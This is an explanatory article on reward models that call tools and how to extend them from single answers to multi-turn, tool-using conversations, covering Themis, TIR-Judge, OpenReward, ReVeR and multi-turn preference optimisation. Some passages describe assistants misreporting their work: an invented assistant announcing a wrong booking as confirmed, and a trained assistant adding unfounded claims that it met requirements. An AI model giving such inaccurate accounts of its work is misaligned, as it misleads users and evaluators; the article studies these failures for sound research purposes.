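# Reward Models That Use Tools, Extended from Single Answers to Multi-Turn Dialogue

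## Background: reward models, tools and what a conversation adds

A reward model is a program that scores text written by a language model. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A tool-augmented reward model can check an answer with a web search, a calculation or a piece of code before scoring it, and the result affects the score. The method began with single answers to single questions. Assistants now do much of their work in conversations, often with tools of their own, and a conversation contains far more for the reward model to check.

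The assistant is the language model that talks to the user. An evaluator is anything that scores the assistant, whether a reward model or an ordinary language model with grading instructions.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

A reward model learns from thousands of preference pairs. For each pair, someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

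To get from comparisons to a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics for contests between two items. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so one writes each strength as e^r. The chance of preferring i then becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

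−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

Here x is the question, y_better and y_worse are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the model gives the better answer 1.5 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each training update adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which widens the gap in favour of the better answer.

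The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss of 0.31, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and the loss does not determine how an answer to one question compares with an answer to another. The usual test of a trained model also compares answers only within pairs. It measures pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model prefers the answer labelled better, and random guessing would get 50%.

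The standard reward model, called a scalar reward model, is a language model with one small extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of the last token (the last word or word fragment) into a single number. The other common kind of evaluator, a generative judge, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score or names the better answer. *OpenReward* (2025) describes generative judges' verdicts as more expressive and more reliable than those of scalar models, but finds that the judges lack knowledge when an answer is long and complex. It proposes letting the judge call tools.

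### Using the score to train an assistant

With a reward model in hand, the developer draws a prompt from a dataset, has the assistant write one or more answers, scores them and updates the assistant towards the answers that scored well. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and the assistant can find text that scores highly without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The assistant's training maximises

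E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( assistant ‖ starting model )

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A large β keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward.

Lambert lists the parts of ordinary reinforcement learning that this setup leaves out. A thermostat that learns by trial and error adjusts the heat, measures how the room changes, and adjusts again. In the standard setup for language models, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole answer counts as one action with one reward, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. This is a fair simplification for one question and one answer, but it fails from the user's second message in a conversation, because that message can depend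 on the first answer.

A scalar reward model can draw only on the knowledge stored in its weights. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) noted that such a model therefore has no access to current events, is weak at arithmetic, and tends to invent facts. They also observed that people who label preference pairs use a search engine or a calculator when a question is hard. Their reward model, Themis, likewise calls outside tools and reasons over the results before it produces a score.

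### A flight booking, and the terms that describe it

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for a flight on 12 May for under $400. The assistant searches and finds flight A at $380. The user then moves the trip to 13 May. A new search returns flight B at $395, still within the budget, and the assistant makes a booking. Finally, the user asks for the price in euros, which is €355.50 at 0.90 euros to the dollar.

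In the good version of this conversation, the assistant books B. In the flawed version, it books A, the flight on the wrong day, then tells the user that the trip on 13 May is confirmed and later gives the price as €355.50. The user reads the same messages in both versions, which differ only in one booking request and in the airline's records. By the time anyone scores the conversation, the fare for B has risen to $430.

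Each search in this story is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the date and the route. According to Lambert, a separate program executes the request and appends the result to the text from which the assistant continues writing. That result, such as "Flight B, $395", is called an observation, while what the assistant tells the user, such as "I found you a flight for $395", is a message.

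A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in response, up to and including its reply. Each tool call or message by the assistant within a turn is a step, so the turn in which the user changes the date has three steps: a search, a booking and a reply. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method for training tool-using assistants, also ends a turn with the final reply, but it counts the user's query and the tool's response as steps too. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and observations, in order.

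The environment state is the condition, at a given moment, of the world outside the conversation that the tools read and change. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) defines it precisely as the contents of a database. The benchmark tests customer-service assistants in a simulated shop and a simulated airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Neither the assistant nor the user can see the database directly, and the assistant can reach it only through tool calls. When a conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with a goal that people annotated in advance and searches the assistant's messages for required facts. In the flight case, the database comparison would expose the flawed version immediately. But the comparison depends on task instructions that allow exactly one correct outcome, and real users' requests have no annotated goal.

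Only some tool calls can change the state. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) separates read operations, such as a product search, from write operations, such as adding money to an account, and lets a write change the state only if the tool's output indicates success. The two fare searches are reads and the booking is a write. A message saying that the booking went through is neither, so the flawed version can sound good whether or not the state has changed.

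### Two sets of tools

"Tool use" here can refer to the assistant or the evaluator. The assistant uses tools to carry out the user's request, and its searches and bookings are part of what the evaluator scores. The evaluator uses tools to check the assistant's work, usually afterwards. Both models, either one or neither may have tools, and the evaluator has quite different material to work with in each case.

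| Who has tools | What the evaluator can go on | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The text of the conversation | The assistant quotes a fare from memory, and the evaluator can judge only how plausible it sounds |
| Only the assistant | The messages, tool calls and observations in the trajectory | The evaluator can notice that the booking request names A, but cannot open the airline's records |
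| Only the evaluator | The text, plus the evaluator's own look-ups | The assistant quotes a fare from memory, and the evaluator runs a search to test it |
| Both | The trajectory, plus the evaluator's own look-ups | The evaluator can open the airline's records and find A, but a fresh fare search returns $430 for B |

The ordinary scalar reward model for a text-only assistant belongs in the top row. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where only the assistant has tools. It trains a family of generative judges, called ToolRM, to tell better tool calls from worse ones, and improves accuracy on pairwise judgements by up to 14.28%. Themis belongs in the third row because it has tools and scores plain-text answers.

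Work on the bottom row is recent. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges access to search, file systems, databases and office software, and had them decide whether tool-using agents had done their tasks properly. It has 155 tasks, with 516 trajectories labelled as successes or failures. Judges with tools reached an average F1 of 0.72, which is 0.13 higher than judges that only read but still leaves many wrong verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a judge misses real successes and when it passes failures. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used a judge on conversations. The judge searches the web and reads full documents, including PDFs, to check whether the sources an assistant cites support its claims. Even the best configuration tested, an assistant that could also search the web, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

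Neither benchmark has a case quite like the flight booking. The tasks in AJ-Bench start from a single instruction, and no user changes the date halfway through. The conversations in HalluHard concern legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, where the assistant makes claims but does not book or cancel anything. Shi and colleagues also left shopping and travel out of their search tasks, partly because prices and ratings change too quickly for a repeatable test. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it excluded the problem that the $430 fare causes.

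### The question left open in 2023

Li and colleagues ended their paper on Themis by suggesting "exploring Themis in multi-turn dialogue generation" as future research. They wrote two sentences on the idea, about the interplay of tools and language in conversation, and did not specify whether the assistant would also have tools or what exactly the reward model would score. Each entry in their dataset consists of a question, a good answer and a bad answer. The open questions are whether an evaluator that calls tools can reliably score a conversation in which the user revises the request and the assistant acts on the world, and whether training on those scores produces a better assistant. In April 2026, Shi and colleagues still described this line of tool-using judges, including Themis, as largely confined to reasoning benchmarks.

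The longer input is a smaller problem than the effect of each reply on the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes static evaluation, where the model supplies only the next reply to an existing transcript, from interactive evaluation, where each reply affects what the user says next. If the assistant had reported that the booking failed, the user probably wouldn't have asked for the price in euros. This also affects the choice of what to score, because the Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same x. Once one assistant has booked A and another has booked B, their histories differ, so their replies about euros no longer answer the same x.

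*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, shows how much harder conversation is for the assistants themselves. It tested nine language models on 2,620 dialogues, each with a deliberately vague opening request and two follow-ups. A user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user, answered the assistant's questions and invented the follow-ups. The best assistant resolved 69.6% of single requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. Much of that gap arises because the second figure requires three successes. If the requests succeeded or failed independently, a 69.6% success rate on each would yield all three about 34% of the time. The real figure is a little higher, so failures cluster in some dialogues. The need for three successes does not explain why all nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request.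 A language model judged success, so its mistakes affect these numbers.

Gholami and colleagues also had a language model grade each dialogue for qualities such as relevance, consistency and efficiency. The ranking of assistants by those grades could differ sharply from the ranking by requests resolved, which is the more worrying result for an evaluator. A dialogue can get good grades even if the user doesn't end up with the right flight.

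Extending a tool-augmented evaluator to conversation raises three difficulties. First, the evaluator must time its tool calls well. Checking after every step requires many calls, but a single check at the end may come after information such as a fare has changed and an early mistake has spread through later turns. Second, it must judge each action against the environment state at the time of the action, but the trajectory may not contain that state. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives this as one reason why judges that only read can fail. Third, the evaluator itself needs to be tested on material like that of *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in which a preference between two trajectories can depend on the plan, the tool logs and several turns of dialogue.

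## How single-turn evaluators use tools

Evaluators used tools to judge single answers well before they were applied to conversations. Each evaluator takes one request with one or more finished answers, checks the answers with tools, and returns a score or a choice. Themis (2023) learned by imitation to call seven tools. Two successors from 2025, TIR-Judge and OpenReward, learned by trial and error. TIR-Judge writes and runs code, and OpenReward searches collections of documents.

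### Themis: five stages from question to score

In one school maths problem that Li and colleagues use as an example, Karlee has 100 grapes and 60 strawberries and gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit. The answer under review says that she has 94 pieces of fruit left, but the correct total is 96. Themis first writes a thought, a sentence saying that it should check the sums with a calculator. The action is a tool call that contains every sum in the answer, and the calculator returns the observation that 60 − 2 × 12 does not equal 34. Themis then writes a rationale, which compares the answer with the observation and concludes that the total is also wrong. Finally, a small extra layer, like that in any scalar reward model, turns the whole record into one number, the reward.

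If one tool call needs the result of another, the first three stages repeat before the rationale. For instance, to find the weather "five days after 20 June", Themis has to call a calendar and then a weather service. The score is therefore r(x, y, c), where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the record of thoughts, calls, observations and rationale. An ordinary reward model computes only r(x, y).

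Themis has to learn two skills at once, ranking answers and using tools, and its training loss has a part for each:

L = L_rank + α · [ Σₜ ( L_tool(t) + β · L_obs(t) ) + ω · L_rationale ]

L_rank is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, applied to scores that depend on c. The terms in the square brackets are ordinary language-model losses, which are small when the model gives a high probability to the text in a recorded example. L_tool(t) covers the thought and the call at the t-th use of a tool, L_obs(t) covers the tool's result, and L_rationale covers the closing passage. The sum runs over all tool calls in the example. The weight α was 1 in the experiments, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary reward model. β and ω are switches set to 0 or 1. Turning off the rationale term cut accuracy from 93.31% to 89.31% overall, and from 99.31% to 68.72% on questions that need two tools in a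 row.

### How the training examples were made

The bracketed terms require examples of good tool use, and no such collection existed for reward models, so Li and colleagues built TARA, with 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items. Some questions came from public datasets and others from templates, and most had only a correct answer. GPT-4 wrote a plausible wrong answer where one was missing, then the thought and tool call for checking an answer. People ran the tool and recorded the result, and GPT-4 then wrote the rationale. The team discarded records with an invalid format, more than three interaction steps, no relevant tool call, or results that could not be parsed. It also matched the punctuation and sentence structure of wrong answers to those of right ones, so that a model could not learn to tell them apart by form.

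The main experiment trained Themis on all the tools together and compared it with a reward model that had no tools. Both used Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model, as their base. The figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent.

| Tool | Source of the questions | Test pairs | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Templates | 106 | 83.96 | 100.00 |
| Weather service | Templates | 158 | 83.54 | 100.00 |
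| Calendar, then weather | Templates | 144 | 81.25 | 99.31 |
| Calculator | School maths problems | 154 | 94.16 | 98.05 |
| Code interpreter | Programming exercises | 189 | 88.36 | 99.47 |
| Translator | Questions in seven languages | 300 | 33.67 | 90.91 |
| Wikipedia search | Queries typed into Google | 284 | 92.61 | 93.31 |
| Google search | Human comparisons of long answers | 134 | 72.39 | 64.92 |
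| All | | 1,469 | 75.63 | 93.31 |

(Li and colleagues list 166 calendar pairs, but only 106 fits their total and their percentages.)

Most of the overall gain of 17.7 points comes from translation. Themis ranked about 260 more pairs correctly than the model without tools, and about 170 of those were translation pairs. The model without tools scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on translation, which suggests that it had learned a misleading cue as well as lacking the languages. Excluding translation, it scored roughly 86% and Themis 94%. The perfect scores on weather are also partly due to how the data was built. The right answers came from the same weather service that Themis calls, and the wrong ones were altered copies, so Themis had to check whether two values matched.

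Search helped little in this setting, although the two search tools supplied more than two thirds of the training items. Themis gained two pairs on Wikipedia questions and lost ten on Google questions. Li and colleagues attributed the Google result to the mixed origins of the data, much of it from Reddit. When they trained separate models for each tool, Themis scored 76.12% on Google questions and its rival scored 65.13%. The labels may also matter, because in every other category one answer is wrong, whereas the Google pairs record which of two long explanations a person preferred. A search can show that a claim is false, but it helps much less when both explanations are sound and one is just clearer.

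### Does Themis follow its tools?

Themis could score answers accurately without using the observations its tools return, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the observations changes the scores. They took cases that Themis had judged correctly and altered what the tool returned. For a question about the weather in New York, the good answer and the original observation were both "Sunny". Changing the observation to "Raining" turned the good answer into a bad one. They report "only a marginal decrease in accuracy" and conclude that Themis bases its judgements on what its tools return. They do not give the size of the decrease or the number of cases, so the test supports their conclusion, but it is unclear how strongly.

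Themis was trained with 1% of observations, chosen at random, blanked out to simulate a failing service, because following a tool helps only when the tool is right. In one of the paper's examples, Themis first writes that it needs no tool, then runs a Google search with an empty query and gets back a dictionary entry for the word "none". In its rationale, Themis writes that the result is of no use and marks the answer down for not addressing the question. This is encouraging, but an empty or absurd result is easier to dismiss than a plausible one that is out of date, and the paper does not test the latter.

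Li and colleagues came closest to testing conversation when they used 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Many entries in that collection contain several turns of dialogue, but the paper and its appendix give only the number of pairs, so it is unknown whether these 150 did. The appendix lists single-turn data as a limitation of the project. Without further training, Themis scored 55.00%, the Vicuna model without tools scored 35.78%, and BERT, a smaller and older model, scored 51.66%. With 150 pairs the standard error is about four points, so 55% is hard to distinguish from guessing. After training on 500 more examples, Themis rose to 70.00% and the Vicuna model to 65.83%. In a larger experiment that added 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs to the training data, Themis scored 77.59% and the Vicuna model 72.34%. That gap is more reliable, but it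 does not show how much of the advantage came from tool calls, which may contribute little to judging politeness or harm.

Li and colleagues also used Themis to train an assistant. On 200 test prompts, people preferred its answers to those of an assistant trained with the ordinary reward model, with a reported average win-rate margin of 32%. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

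### TIR-Judge: learning to check by running code

Themis learned to use tools by imitating examples GPT-4 had written. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to let the evaluator find its own way of checking answers. Its evaluator, TIR-Judge, is a generative judge with one tool, a Python interpreter. It writes reasoning and a program, reads the program's output, and continues until it gives a verdict. It can score a single answer, choose between two, or pick the best of several.

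The training applies reinforcement learning to the evaluator itself, with human or automatic preference labels as the answer key. For each case the evaluator produces eight judgements. Each receives a reward, and an update makes the judgements that earned more than the group's average more likely. The reward is

R = R_c × ( 0.1 + 0.9 · I[ R_t = 1 and R_f = 1 ] )

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_t is 1 if every program ran without error and there were at most three of them. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. I[…] is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with clean code receives a reward of 1, and a correct verdict after a crash or a fourth program receives 0.1. Because the terms are multiplied, a wrong verdict receives 0 even if the code is clean, so the evaluator gets no reward for running programs that do not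 lead it to the right answer.

R_f also withholds the format credit if the evaluator uses any tool on a prompt about safety or general helpfulness. This is sensible when the only tool is a Python interpreter, which can check word counts but not tact. If the tools included a bookings database, the rule would discourage the evaluator from looking up facts it needs to judge answers to ordinary requests for help.

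Xu and colleagues trained two versions on about 26,000 preference examples. One started from 10,000 worked judgements by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher model and alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of its own attempts that were correct, free of errors and preferably short.

In one example, the prompt is to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os, and the judge must choose between two responses. Qwen3-8B, the open model from which TIR-Judge was built, counts without code and gets 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, yet prefers the second for having more. TIR-Judge uses code to count and gets 58 and 60, so both meet the minimum. It chooses the first because the second contains lower-case text.

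Access to an interpreter did not produce this behaviour by itself. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 65.5% of pairs without the interpreter and 65.7% with it. TIR-Judge-Zero, the trained version, reached 75.7%. On a test of instruction following in which the evaluator scores answers one at a time, the interpreter cut the untrained model's accuracy from 55.9% to 27.1%, and the trained version reached 66.8%. Some of the improvement must come from the training rather than the tool, so Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was better at judging reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better at judging chat and safety.

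Running code also cannot give an evaluator a fact it lacks. On RewardBench 2, where the evaluator picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4%, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, a far larger model. TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but much lower on factual questions (64.8% to 82.7%).

The paper describes its method as "multi-turn reinforcement learning", which could mislead readers looking for work on conversation. Each turn is an exchange in which the evaluator sends a program to the interpreter and receives its output. The user sends only one prompt.

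### OpenReward: searching for evidence about long answers

*OpenReward* starts from the weakness on facts. Its evaluator compares two long answers to a question and can search Wikipedia, a library of scientific papers, or the medical literature. After reading the results of each search, it either searches again or names the better answer. The answers in its dataset average about 580 tokens, compared with about 50 in TARA, so an error can be confined to one clause of an otherwise sound answer.

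The reward again ties tool use to a correct verdict:

R = R_correct + sign(R_correct) · λ · R_tool

R_correct is 1 for the right choice, and R_tool is 1 if the evaluator chose a suitable tool. The sign function is 1 when R_correct is positive and 0 otherwise, so tool use earns reward only when the choice is right. With λ at 0.5, a right choice with a suitable tool earns 1.5, a right choice without one earns 1, and a wrong choice earns 0. The team also tried removing parts of this formula. When they rewarded only correct choices, the evaluator stopped searching and guessed from the text. When they rewarded tool use whether or not the choice was right, the evaluator searched far too much because searching alone earned reward.

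A language model generated OpenReward's training data by writing questions about documents and answering each one twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. This produced over 27,000 pairs with no human labelling. On new pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter OpenReward chose correctly in 91.33% of cases. GPT-4o with search tools scored 62.80%, and RM-R1, a judge that uses no tools, scored 68.00% after training on the same 27,000 pairs.

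Part of that 91% may reflect how the pairs were made. In a sample pair in the paper's appendix, one answer opens by admitting that the information provided does not cover the topic, so a judge could guess without searching which answer was written without the document. RM-R1 also improved from 54.17% to 68.00% on these tests without looking anything up, which suggests the same thing. Most of OpenReward's lead disappears on two benchmarks from other sources, where it averaged 78.54% and RRM, a text-only judge trained on 420,000 examples, averaged 78.14%. The team points out that several rivals' training data overlap with one of those benchmarks, which would inflate the rivals' scores.

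OpenReward had a small positive effect when used to train an assistant. The team used it to choose better and worse answers from an existing dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on those choices. The assistant's average score on three knowledge tests rose from 45.93% to 48.03%, compared with 47.11% when RM-R1 made the choices.

### Successors and new measurements in 2026

The most direct successor so far still judges single answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, split the job between two small models. The first reads only the instruction and writes a list of criteria, some of them hard rules ("at least 15 uses of the letter p") and others matters of degree, such as vivid language. The second judges one answer against the list and may run up to three Python programs. Each hard rule is worth 0 or 1, and each quality gets a mark from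 0 to 100. The total is

S = (number of hard rules satisfied) + (sum of quality marks) / (101 × number of qualities)

The second part always stays below 1, so style cannot make up for a broken rule. This evaluator, ReVeR, averaged 69.1% over eleven sets of preference pairs, compared with 66.3% for the best earlier rubric-based model. Much larger judges that only read the answers, without using tools, still did better on general chat.

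Liu and Wang also trained the same assistant with each of several evaluators and examined its 541 answers to a test of precise instructions. After training with Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, 133 answers ended in a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of them explicitly claimed to have met the requirements. The untrained assistant's counts were 10 and 1. The share of prompts on which the assistant met every requirement, under strict checking, fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Training with ReVeR produced at most 23 such endings and two such claims. A judge that cannot check claims of compliance allows this outcome but does not make it inevitable, since training with another judge without tools produced only 17 such endings and one such claim.

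*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* ran Themis's released code on three common benchmarks of answer pairs and obtained 52.0%, 50.2% and 51.1%, which is about chance. What Themis learned from TARA did not carry over to other kinds of question. The survey finds "no uniform agentic advantage" on these benchmarks and notes that text-only judges match or slightly beat the best tool user on one of them, JudgeBench. That last comparison appears to understate how well tool users do. The 66.7% it lists for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge is the figure that Xu and colleagues give for a version half that size that scores answers one at a time. Their larger models reached 72.0% and 72.6% when choosing between two answers, compared with 67.7% for the best text-only judge in the survey's comparison.

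When evaluators compare fixed pairs of answers, tools help with some questions and not others. Tools help more consistently when the evidence lies outside the text. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, which covers such cases, tools helped every model, and weaker models with tools performed about as well as the strongest models without them. A booking made during a conversation is also evidence outside the text.

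### Where the flight booking breaks these designs

Themis, TIR-Judge, OpenReward and ReVeR can all check things that a reader would miss. All four are designed for a task with one prompt, one finished answer, and a world that doesn't change. The flight conversation differs on all three points.

Every formula above contains a single x, the request that the answer has to satisfy. The traveller made three requests, and the verdict depends on which one is used as x. If x is the last message, the question about euros, an evaluator with a calculator multiplies $395 by 0.90, gets €355.50, and approves the reply in both versions of the conversation. But in the flawed version the assistant had booked flight A at $380, so the true cost was €342. If x is the first message, the wrong booking looks right, because flight A is on 12 May and under $400. Putting the whole conversation into x avoids both mistakes,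 but the evaluator then has to work out that the budget from the first message still applies and the date does not. None of the training sets described here was built to teach that, because their questions do not change.

Single-turn evaluators assume that the response y contains everything they need to judge it. Liu and Wang make this assumption explicit when they define a mechanical criterion as one whose truth can be computed from the text of the response. A criterion about the length of a letter meets that definition. "The assistant booked the flight on 13 May" sounds just as factual but does not meet it, because the messages to the traveller are the same in both versions. A Python program can find the words "13 May" and "confirmed" in both, but an evaluator that sees only those messages has no grounds for preferring the good version. The assistant's announcement that the trip is confirmed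 also closely resembles the claims of compliance that appeared after training with Rubric-ARM.

Each of these systems checks answers against a source whose results don't change over time. A Python program returns the same count every time, OpenReward's Wikipedia search runs on a copy from 2018, and the weather questions in TARA are about specific dates. Fares, however, do change. Suppose the assistant correctly reports that flight B costs $395, and the fare has risen to $430 by the time the evaluator checks it. An evaluator that has learned to favour its tools' results over the assistant's claims, as the altered-observation test suggests Themis did, would mark the report as false. Later changes can also hide a real error. If the traveller notices the wrong date and has the booking changed before anyone scores the conversation, the airline's records will show flight B and no trace of the assistant's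 mistake.

The evaluator's own tool calls can also have side effects. Repeating a calculation or a Wikipedia search does no harm, so none of these designs needed a rule about which calls an evaluator may repeat. But repeating the assistant's booking request to check whether it works could buy the traveller a second seat.

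## Choosing what to score: a reply, a turn or the whole conversation

A developer can have the evaluator score one reply given the conversation so far, score every turn and combine the results, or give the whole conversation a single score. This choice determines what annotators have to read, what the evaluator has to check, and whether the assistant learns to favor replies that look good immediately or replies that help it succeed later in the conversation.

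### Three units of scoring

Let h_t be the history up to and including the user's t-th message, a_t the assistant's response to it (including tool calls), and C a complete conversation of T turns.

| Unit | Formula | The annotator's job | The tool-using evaluator's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | r(h_t, a_t) | Compare two responses to the same history | Check one response, at the time the assistant gives it |
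| Turns, combined | R = f(r_1, …, r_T) | Label every turn of a finished conversation | Check all T turns, each against the environment state at that turn |
| Conversation | R(C) | Compare two full conversations, or mark one as a success or failure | Check what the user ended up with against what the user finally wanted |

Scoring individual replies requires the fewest changes to a single-answer reward model. The history h_t replaces x in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the comparison is fair because both candidates follow the same history. The evaluator can also look up a $395 fare before it changes. But whoever labels the pair has to guess how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation.

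Turn scoring shows where a conversation went wrong. In the flawed flight conversation, the booking turn would score badly and the opening search well. But people may struggle to supply turn-by-turn labels. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of support for people in crisis, had clinicians label conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for labels of the final turn but about 0.03 for turn-by-turn labels of the same conversations. The team withdrew the analysis that relied on the turn-by-turn labels. The final-turn labels followed a rubric, which may explain part of the difference.

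Scoring a whole conversation means judging whether the user got what they wanted, which is often easier than judging a single reply or turn. But one score for ten turns doesn't identify which turn caused a failure. When these scores are used to train an assistant, a score for the whole conversation is called an outcome reward and a score for a single turn is called a turn reward.

Ignoring the history would be easier than any of these, since large collections of single-turn preferences already exist. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, measured how much the history alone changes a reply. They took instructions from a single-turn benchmark and placed related requests and answers before them, for up to eight user turns in all. The final instruction still makes sense by itself, so the assistant does not need the earlier turns. GPT-4.1 then compared the replies given with and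 without that history.

GPT-5 Chat beat a fixed set of GPT-4 answers 88.5% of the time without the conversation history and 83.5% with it. Against its own single-turn answers, its replies with history won only 40.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Nine of the ten models tested fell below 50%. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, raised this second win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Adding the same number to its preference training raised the win rate from 35.0% to 41.2% without that loss. Because the earlier turns are fixed, the experiment doesn't measure how a reply affects the rest of a conversation.

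### When the better reply leads to the worse outcome

Suppose the traveller writes on a Wednesday, "Find me a flight next Friday," which could mean in two days or in nine. If the assistant guesses the date and quotes a fare, an evaluator scores the reply 0.7. If it asks which Friday the traveller means, the evaluator scores the reply 0.5 because it contains no flight. Guessing leads to the right booking in 40% of conversations, and asking does so in 90%.

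Reply scoring favors the guess, 0.7 to 0.5. A conversation score of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.4 for the guess and 0.9 for the question, so it favors the question. If a developer multiplies the conversation score by a weight w and adds it to the reply score, the guess scores 0.7 + 0.4w and the question scores 0.5 + 0.9w. The question scores higher whenever w is above 0.4.

The better criterion is also noisier. If an annotator compares one conversation of each kind, only the one with the question succeeds 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), and only the one with the guess succeeds 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). The other 42% are ties, where both succeed or both fail. With three conversations of each kind, the question has more successes about 85% of the time, and the guess has more about 3% of the time.

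In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that annotators of existing preference data usually rank candidates for the next reply without seeing what follows. This can favour a complete answer that assumes what the user meant over a useful question. They instead had a simulated user answer each clarifying question and the assistant respond, then based the preference on whether the final answer was the one that user wanted. When a direct answer and a question tied, they preferred the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

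They trained three small language models to ask better questions, first with an ordinary single-turn reward model and then with the new labels. The test had 1,960 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Switching from the single-turn reward model to labels based on the later outcome raised the F1 of the final answers from 28.3% to 32.8% for Llama 2, from 30.9% to 36.5% for Llama 3 and from 29.5% to 33.9% for Gemma. For Llama 3, the single-turn reward model did slightly worse than no preference training (31.5%). These systems always asked one question, and GPT-4 played the users, so the gains show that the questions were useful but not that real people would put up with them.

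### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* for moving the comparison to the end of the conversation. They reason that only a full conversation shows whether the assistant reached its objective, and that labels on intermediate actions can mislead because an action's quality depends on later ones. Besides the clarifying question, they give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The offer looks bad by itself but can be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

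The formal setting is a contextual Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. A context c, such as an opening prompt, starts the conversation. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the assistant's next message, and the user's reply produces the next state. After H steps, a preference model compares two finished conversations, C and C′, and gives the probability P(C ≻ C′ | c) that C is better. The conversations only need to share the same c, so they can diverge after the first message.

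The aim is an assistant π* that holds its own against every alternative:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a conversation by π beats one by π′. Any assistant has a 50% chance against itself, so no rival can beat π* more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The definition doesn't use scores, so it still applies when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent.

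The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization or MTPO, approaches π* through self-play. In each round, the current assistant produces two conversations from the same context, and the preference model compares their endings. From many such comparisons the method estimates Q(h, a), the chance that a conversation which continues from history h with message a will beat one of the assistant's own conversations, less a penalty for straying from the starting model. It then updates the probability of each message:

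new π(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h)^(αη) · π(a | h)^(1 − αη) · e^(η · Q(h, a))

The starting model is μ, the strength of the penalty is α, and the size of the update is η. In the example of the two Fridays, if the assistant starts by guessing half the time and asking half the time, its success rate is 65%. If the preference model prefers success to failure and splits ties evenly, asking beats the assistant's own conversations with probability 0.625, and guessing beats them with probability 0.375. With η = 1, one update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.25, or about 1.28, and the share of questions rises from 50% to 56%. All the credit comes from how the conversations end, so the message itself never gets a score.

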